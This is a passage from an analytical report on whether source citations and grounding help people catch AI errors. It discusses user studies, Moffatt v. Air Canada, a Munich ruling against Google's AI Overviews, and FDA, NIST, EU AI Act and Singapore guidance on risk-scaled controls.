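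Other experiments also favour sources over explanations. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large 2025 trial in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit from citations that led to the steps of a data analysis. People who saw these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. The citations helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones, rather than raising or lowering their trust in all claims.

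A more detailed display of sources can lower people's trust in a model without changing how much of its text they keep. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written text with it and did a similar task with ordinary source links. Their average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.22 with the links. Yet they kept about as much of the model's text (a similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.73) and found the new interface harder to use. The sample was small, and the study measured how much people edited, not how many errors they corrected.

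*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) also points out that ordinary citations give users access to the sources without showing which statements are most likely to be wrong. Highlighting doubtful passages has had mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which both disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words sometimes reduced reliance on wrong answers, but neither reliably helped people distinguish good advice from bad. In another trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task.

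### How many errors readers catch

The share of errors that readers catch depends on two rates:

Share caught = share of wrong answers checked × share of those in which the reader notices the mismatch

Suppose a system gives 1,000 wrong answers, each citing a page that contradicts it. The table uses the lowest and highest detection rates from the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

| Share of wrong answers checked | Errors caught if readers notice 41% | Errors caught if readers notice 81% |
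|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 8 |
| 10% | 41 | 81 |
| 50% | 205 | 405 |
| 100% | 410 | 810 |

The 1% row matches Pew's click rate, and the 10% row is close to the rate at which participants in Ding and colleagues' study hovered over a citation. These rates come from different tasks, so the table is only an illustration. It suggests that getting people to check matters more than helping them check well. If readers check 1% of wrong answers, they can catch at most 10 of the 1,000 errors, however carefully they check. An operator could display the relevant passage beside the answer so that readers don't have to click, though they may still not read it.

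Readers may catch more errors if wrong answers look suspicious. If they check 10% of all answers but 30% of the wrong ones, and notice 81% of the mismatches in the answers they check, they catch 243 of every 1,000 errors. They would catch 81 if they checked only 10% of the wrong answers.

Readers will catch fewer errors if the cited pages don't reveal them. If 400 of the 1,000 answers accurately repeat an outdated page or omit an exception stated on another page, readers who check every citation will catch at most 486 errors (600 × 81%).

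### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot error that the customer could have found with one click. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

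The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a real Air Canada page on the subject, but the page contradicted the reply. It said the airline did not accept requests for these fares after travel. The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the page.

Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced rate six days after the conversation. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline still did not pay the refund.

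The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one of its pages more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot because he had no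 reason to know which part was wrong. Rivers did not expect an airline passenger to verify the chatbot's answer, although courts expect lawyers to verify what an AI tool gives them.

Moffatt had claimed 880 Canadian dollars. An employee had told him by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. Rivers added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway, which brought the cost of the two flights to $979.48. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the damages were $650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, the airline owed $812.02.

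The decision has had far more influence than its legal standing suggests. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley described it as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

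Rivers also did not need to decide how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, because Air Canada did not show that it had taken any care. The airline mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but never produced them. A company with a record of careful testing, or a clear contract term, could therefore argue that its case is different.

### Links and warnings as a defence

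A German court has since considered the argument about links more directly. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on false statements about two publishing companies in Google's AI Overviews. A January search for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered complaints. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, explains that Google's system had linked the publishers to information about other, disreputable companies.

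Each section of the overview had an icon that opened the relevant sources. Google argued that users could check these links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this defence because, according to PC Gamer, the chance to check a statement does not normally free a company from liability for it. *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet* reports that the judges also said the overviews would be much less useful if people had to verify every link.

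The judges treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protections that German law gives to ordinary search results. According to PPC Land, they had three reasons: the overview was in Google's own words, it contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and protecting Google would have left the publishers with no legal remedy. The second reason makes citation support legally important, since a summary that kept to its sources might have been easier to defend.

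The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. The order was an interim injunction, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*. Google said in June that it would appeal. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that a second German court has since also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

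The Munich case differs from Moffatt's because the false answer was about the publishers, and they had not relied on it. The links did not protect them, since the harm came from other people who read the overview and did not check it. The case therefore doesn't establish that a reader who loses money after ignoring a link can recover it from Google. Later rulings on that question seem scarce.

A company might still defend itself by placing a prominent warning beside each answer. Air Canada produced no such warning in evidence, and according to Connor, the Munich judges found nothing in the overview warning readers that it might be unreliable. If a court accepted that defence, users would bear more of the losses, but the trials of general warnings give little reason to expect users to catch more of the errors.

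## How rules scale the requirement with risk

Courts and tribunals decide who pays after a wrong answer has done harm. Regulators and standards bodies can act earlier by setting out what a system must show its users or which tests it should pass before release. Most expect more of a system as the possible harm grows, but few specify grounding or citation as the way to reduce that harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest, because whether it regulates certain medical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the basis of the software's recommendations.

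### Four conditions for staying outside device regulation

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. Developers of device software may need the agency's clearance or approval before they sell it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The criteria are law, but the agency's advice on meeting them is not binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four:

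1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

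The first criterion depends on the type of data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. A tool that answers questions from medical papers will usually meet this criterion.

The second criterion works somewhat like a requirement to use an approved corpus. Besides guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, the FDA accepts similar information if someone has independently verified that it is accurate, reliable, supported by evidence and "not omitting material information". A tool that searched the open web would have trouble meeting that standard. The condition about omissions applies to the source, not the answer, so a complete guideline would qualify even if the model's answer left out the guideline's warning about kidney disease.

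### What the doctor must be able to see

For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients and the medical information it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the software produces its recommendations, what data it relies on, and how well it performed in clinical studies. A doctor could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the software on children. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag any that are missing or corrupted.

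The sources should be identifiable and available to the doctor, for example as a guideline with its date or version. The date can alert the doctor to an outdated source. For information about prescription drugs, the FDA goes further and says developers should keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to get current information. For instance, a tool that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted source such as DailyMed, a database of drug labels.

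The FDA also warns against giving doctors too much information. It wants the details that matter most for the decision to come first, with more available on request. An undifferentiated list of 33 references, OpenEvidence's average per prompt, would fit that advice poorly.

The word "basis" implies that a source influenced the recommendation (citation faithfulness) rather than merely agreeing with it. The FDA's examples likewise refer to the studies "being relied upon", but the agency does not say how the developer of a generative tool could demonstrate such reliance. The experiments on smaller models suggest that a list of references is not enough to demonstrate it.

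### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The FDA argues that this bias gets worse when she has no time to consider other information. It therefore considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, no matter how well the software presents its sources. The FDA also takes the degree of automation into account.

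Small changes in a tool's purpose can therefore change its legal position. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. The agency similarly distinguishes between recommending a course of care for chronic low back pain and doing so for acute pain after an injury.

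Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That evidence is thin, but the concern is reasonable. People in the experiment on threatened animals relied too much on a model's explanation even though the task wasn't urgent, and a doctor with one minute to act doesn't have time to read a clinical study.

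The law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not define "time-critical". The agency's examples do not fully clarify the term. Its list of potentially exempt software includes standard sets of orders for admitting patients to critical care, provided that the software also meets the fourth criterion.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, treated urgency under the third criterion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) lists urgency among the conditions for counting as a recommendation. The agency moved it to the fourth criterion on 6 January 2026, then reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover wording. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras, confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that urgency is still a factor. The move makes little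 practical difference because software has to meet all four criteria.

The FDA's treatment of single recommendations changed more. In 2022 it expected exempt software to offer a list of options, which made little sense when only one option was medically appropriate. It now says it will not enforce device requirements in such cases if the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

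Cooley describes this as allowing software with a single recommendation to qualify for the exemption. Covington instead argues that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law, and the guidance supports that view. A tool that recommends one specific treatment still fails the third criterion, but the FDA has chosen not to act. The tool's developer therefore depends on a policy that the agency could change. The FDA does not explain how to decide when only one option is appropriate.

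This matters for answer tools because they often give one answer. A doctor shown a single option can accept it without the comparison that several options would require, so she depends more on being able to check its basis.

### Two similar tools on opposite sides of the line

The FDA gives two examples of software that differ mainly in what they let the doctor check. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other depression treatments. Both search a database of clinical studies using the diagnosis and demographics in the patient's record, and neither is for urgent decisions.

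| What the doctor has | Chemotherapy tool | Depression tool |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list of authorised treatments | Yes | Yes |
| The patient information used in the analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Enough time and training to assess the studies | Yes | Yes |
| The full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the labelling | Yes | No |
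| **Result** | **Exempt, if it meets the other three criteria** | **Regulated as a device** |

The chemotherapy tool also explains how it selected the studies and ranked the drugs, and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random. If it ranks a drug first for a 78-year-old woman, her doctor can open the closest study, see that nobody in it was over 65, and give the ranking less weight. A doctor using the depression tool sees a similar ranking but has no good way to discover such a mismatch.

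Chemotherapy is at least as dangerous as most treatments for depression, so the severity of a mistake cannot explain why the FDA treats the two tools differently. The FDA's distinction depends on whether a professional has the material, training and time to catch the mistake. Better disclosure could presumably change how the FDA treats the depression tool, even if its recommendations stayed the same.

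That is a sensible use of citation as a control, but it only requires the software to make checking possible. Nobody has to show that doctors check or that they find errors when they do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. The doctors in the Real-POCQi study probably opened few references. A developer could learn much more by planting errors in a test version and counting how many the doctors caught.

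### Patients and generative AI

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. If a developer offers the same treatment recommendations to patients, the software is a device, however well it cites its sources. The FDA gives the example of a tool that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes, which is also ineligible because the decision is urgent.

The FDA has separate policies of not enforcing device requirements for some low-risk software, even when it counts as a device. Covington notes that the agency once proposed such a policy for some patient decision tools but left it out of both the 2022 and 2026 guidance. Developers of health chatbots and symptom checkers therefore got no new answers in January. The FDA planned to revise its policy on mobile medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year, which might clarify its position.

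Although the FDA had promoted the guidance as relevant to AI, Covington also calls it silent on the subject, which is only a slight exaggeration. The guidance mentions AI and machine learning as one example of a method that a developer might have to describe, but it does not discuss chatbots for doctors or explain how a generative model could meet the criteria.

The criteria fit software with a fixed purpose much better than they fit a chatbot. A doctor might ask a chatbot for a guideline on high blood pressure and, a minute later, ask it what to do for a patient who has stopped breathing. Only the first question suits the exemption. The FDA has a policy for products that combine exempt and regulated functions, but a chatbot has no obvious boundary between them. A developer could create a boundary by detecting urgent questions and declining to answer them, but would then need to know how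 often the detector failed.

### NIST on checking sources and citations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind. The generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) warns that a model may invent citations that seem to justify its answer and so increase misplaced trust. It recommends that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use.

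NIST's advice on citations applies to those a system already produces. NIST does not recommend that every system cite sources, or that high-risk systems do. It also suggests verifying that the data for retrieval-augmented generation is "grounded", but does not define the word. Because the suggestion concerns the data and not the answers, it probably means checking that the documents are sound. Even if an organisation checks the documents thoroughly, the model could still add claims that are not in them.

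NIST's approach to risk is similarly general. Its profile lists factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, such as harm to public safety or fundamental rights and unreliable performance, but leaves each organisation to define the tiers and choose the controls for each. NIST recommends minimum performance levels for release, rules for which questions the system should refuse, and independent evaluations proportional to the risk. It also warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. New York could have avoided some of its chatbot's worst answers by following this advice, but the city launched the chatbot before NIST published the profile, and NIST had no power to make the city comply.

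### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its duties depend on how an AI system is used. The uses it lists as high-risk include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and helping judges research and interpret the law. The list does not include a law firm's research tool or a chatbot that only explains the rules on benefits.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to declare that level and how they measured it. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

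None of these articles mentions retrieval or citation. Grounding may help a provider reach the required accuracy, and citations may help an official interpret an answer before acting on it, but providers can meet the duties in other ways. Providers must also declare which accuracy measure they used as well as the result, which is useful because New York and the British government calculated the accuracy of their chatbots so differently.

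The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers should check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

### Singapore's tests for whole applications

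Singapore has published the most detailed advice on testing grounded systems. The advice is based partly on a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes that people tolerate fewer errors in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot, and that connecting a model to existing data and software creates more places where it can fail.

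*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, considers both the severity and likelihood of harm. Severity rises if a system affects health or life opportunities, serves vulnerable people or faces the public. Errors are more likely to cause harm if nobody reviews the output, or if there is so much of it that reviewers get tired and miss things. When the stakes are higher, the kit recommends testing more subjects, repeating runs, and looking at the worst score as well as the average.

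For systems that use retrieval, IMDA recommends testing the search and the writing separately. It suggests measuring groundedness when there are no reference answers to compare against, as with a human resources chatbot that answers questions about frequently changing policies. It also recommends testing that a system limited to certain subjects declines questions about others. KnowOrNot, a free government tool, generates questions from an organisation's own documents, removes the relevant information one piece at a time, and checks whether the model still answers. An employer could use it to remove the adoption rule from the staff handbook and see whether the assistant invents a notice period.

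IMDA says that a developer may put the accuracy of each statement ahead of completeness, because users can ask follow-up questions. This advice is risky because some users, like the adopting employee who reads "eight weeks", would not know to ask.

IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, preferably before testing so that nobody lowers it to fit the results. For severe or irreversible harm, it recommends "hard-gates", which allow no failures on the test. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or inappropriate answers, and its default pass mark of 95% would allow 80 failures if an agency ran them all. But a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

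Even a perfect test result is limited evidence. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing every question in a set of 300 independent test questions (0.99³⁰⁰). IMDA accepts that a system may pass a hard-gate and still fail in unusual cases.

IMDA's guidelines do not require citations, but they include a case study of GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments and matches its text to the source so that users can check it. It also highlights weakly supported paragraphs and names that do not appear in the judgment. The developers added these features after automatic and human tests exposed errors. Highlighting has had mixed results in experiments, so its value would depend on whether it helps lawyers catch more mistakes.

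### Controls by level of risk

None of these texts requires every AI system to ground its answers or cite sources. The US exempts medical software from device regulation only if users can review the basis for its recommendations, but a developer can choose regulation instead. NIST recommends checking any citations a system gives, and IMDA recommends testing groundedness where a system uses retrieval. The EU requires accuracy, transparency and human oversight, which grounding and citation may help provide.

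The table below combines the texts with the evidence on how these controls work. "Rule" means a legal requirement or a condition of a legal exemption, "guidance" means an agency recommends the control or has explained how it applies the law, and "inference" means no text requires or recommends the control at that level. The order of the rows is also an inference, because no agency ranks all these uses together. An operator would normally add each level's controls to those from the levels below.

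| Use, from low to high risk | Control | What the texts support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a poem | Optional links | IMDA considers errors here low-impact, and no text calls for links | Inference |
| Staff questions about parking | Approved corpus | IMDA advises simple tests even when risks are minor, but no text requires a restricted set of documents | Inference |
| Customer service | Abstention outside the permitted subject | NIST advises defining which questions to refuse, and IMDA advises testing refusals | Guidance |
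| Public information on tax, benefits or housing | Mandatory citation | NIST advises verifying citations but not requiring them | Inference |
| Public information on tax, benefits or housing | Checks before release | NIST and IMDA advise setting a pass mark, and IMDA allows no failures for severe harm | Guidance |
| Deciding eligibility for public benefits in the EU | Expert sign-off on each decision | The AI Act requires oversight by people who can override the system, but does not specify sign-off on every output | Rule for oversight, inference for sign-off |
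| Non-urgent treatment options for US doctors | Mandatory citation | The exemption requires a basis the doctor can review, and the FDA advises identifying the sources | Rule for review, guidance for citation |
| Non-urgent treatment options for US doctors | Expert sign-off | The exemption requires that the doctor not rely primarily on the software | Rule for independent judgement, inference for formal sign-off |
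| Treatment recommendations for US patients, or urgent ones for doctors | Device regulation, including checks before release where the FDA requires them | The exemption covers only professionals, and the FDA excludes urgent decisions | Rule for patients, guidance for urgency |
| Any question where an error could be grave and neither a strict filter nor a person can catch it in time | No generated answer; show the approved text or refer the user to a person | No text requires this, but the cost of a missed error can justify it | Inference |
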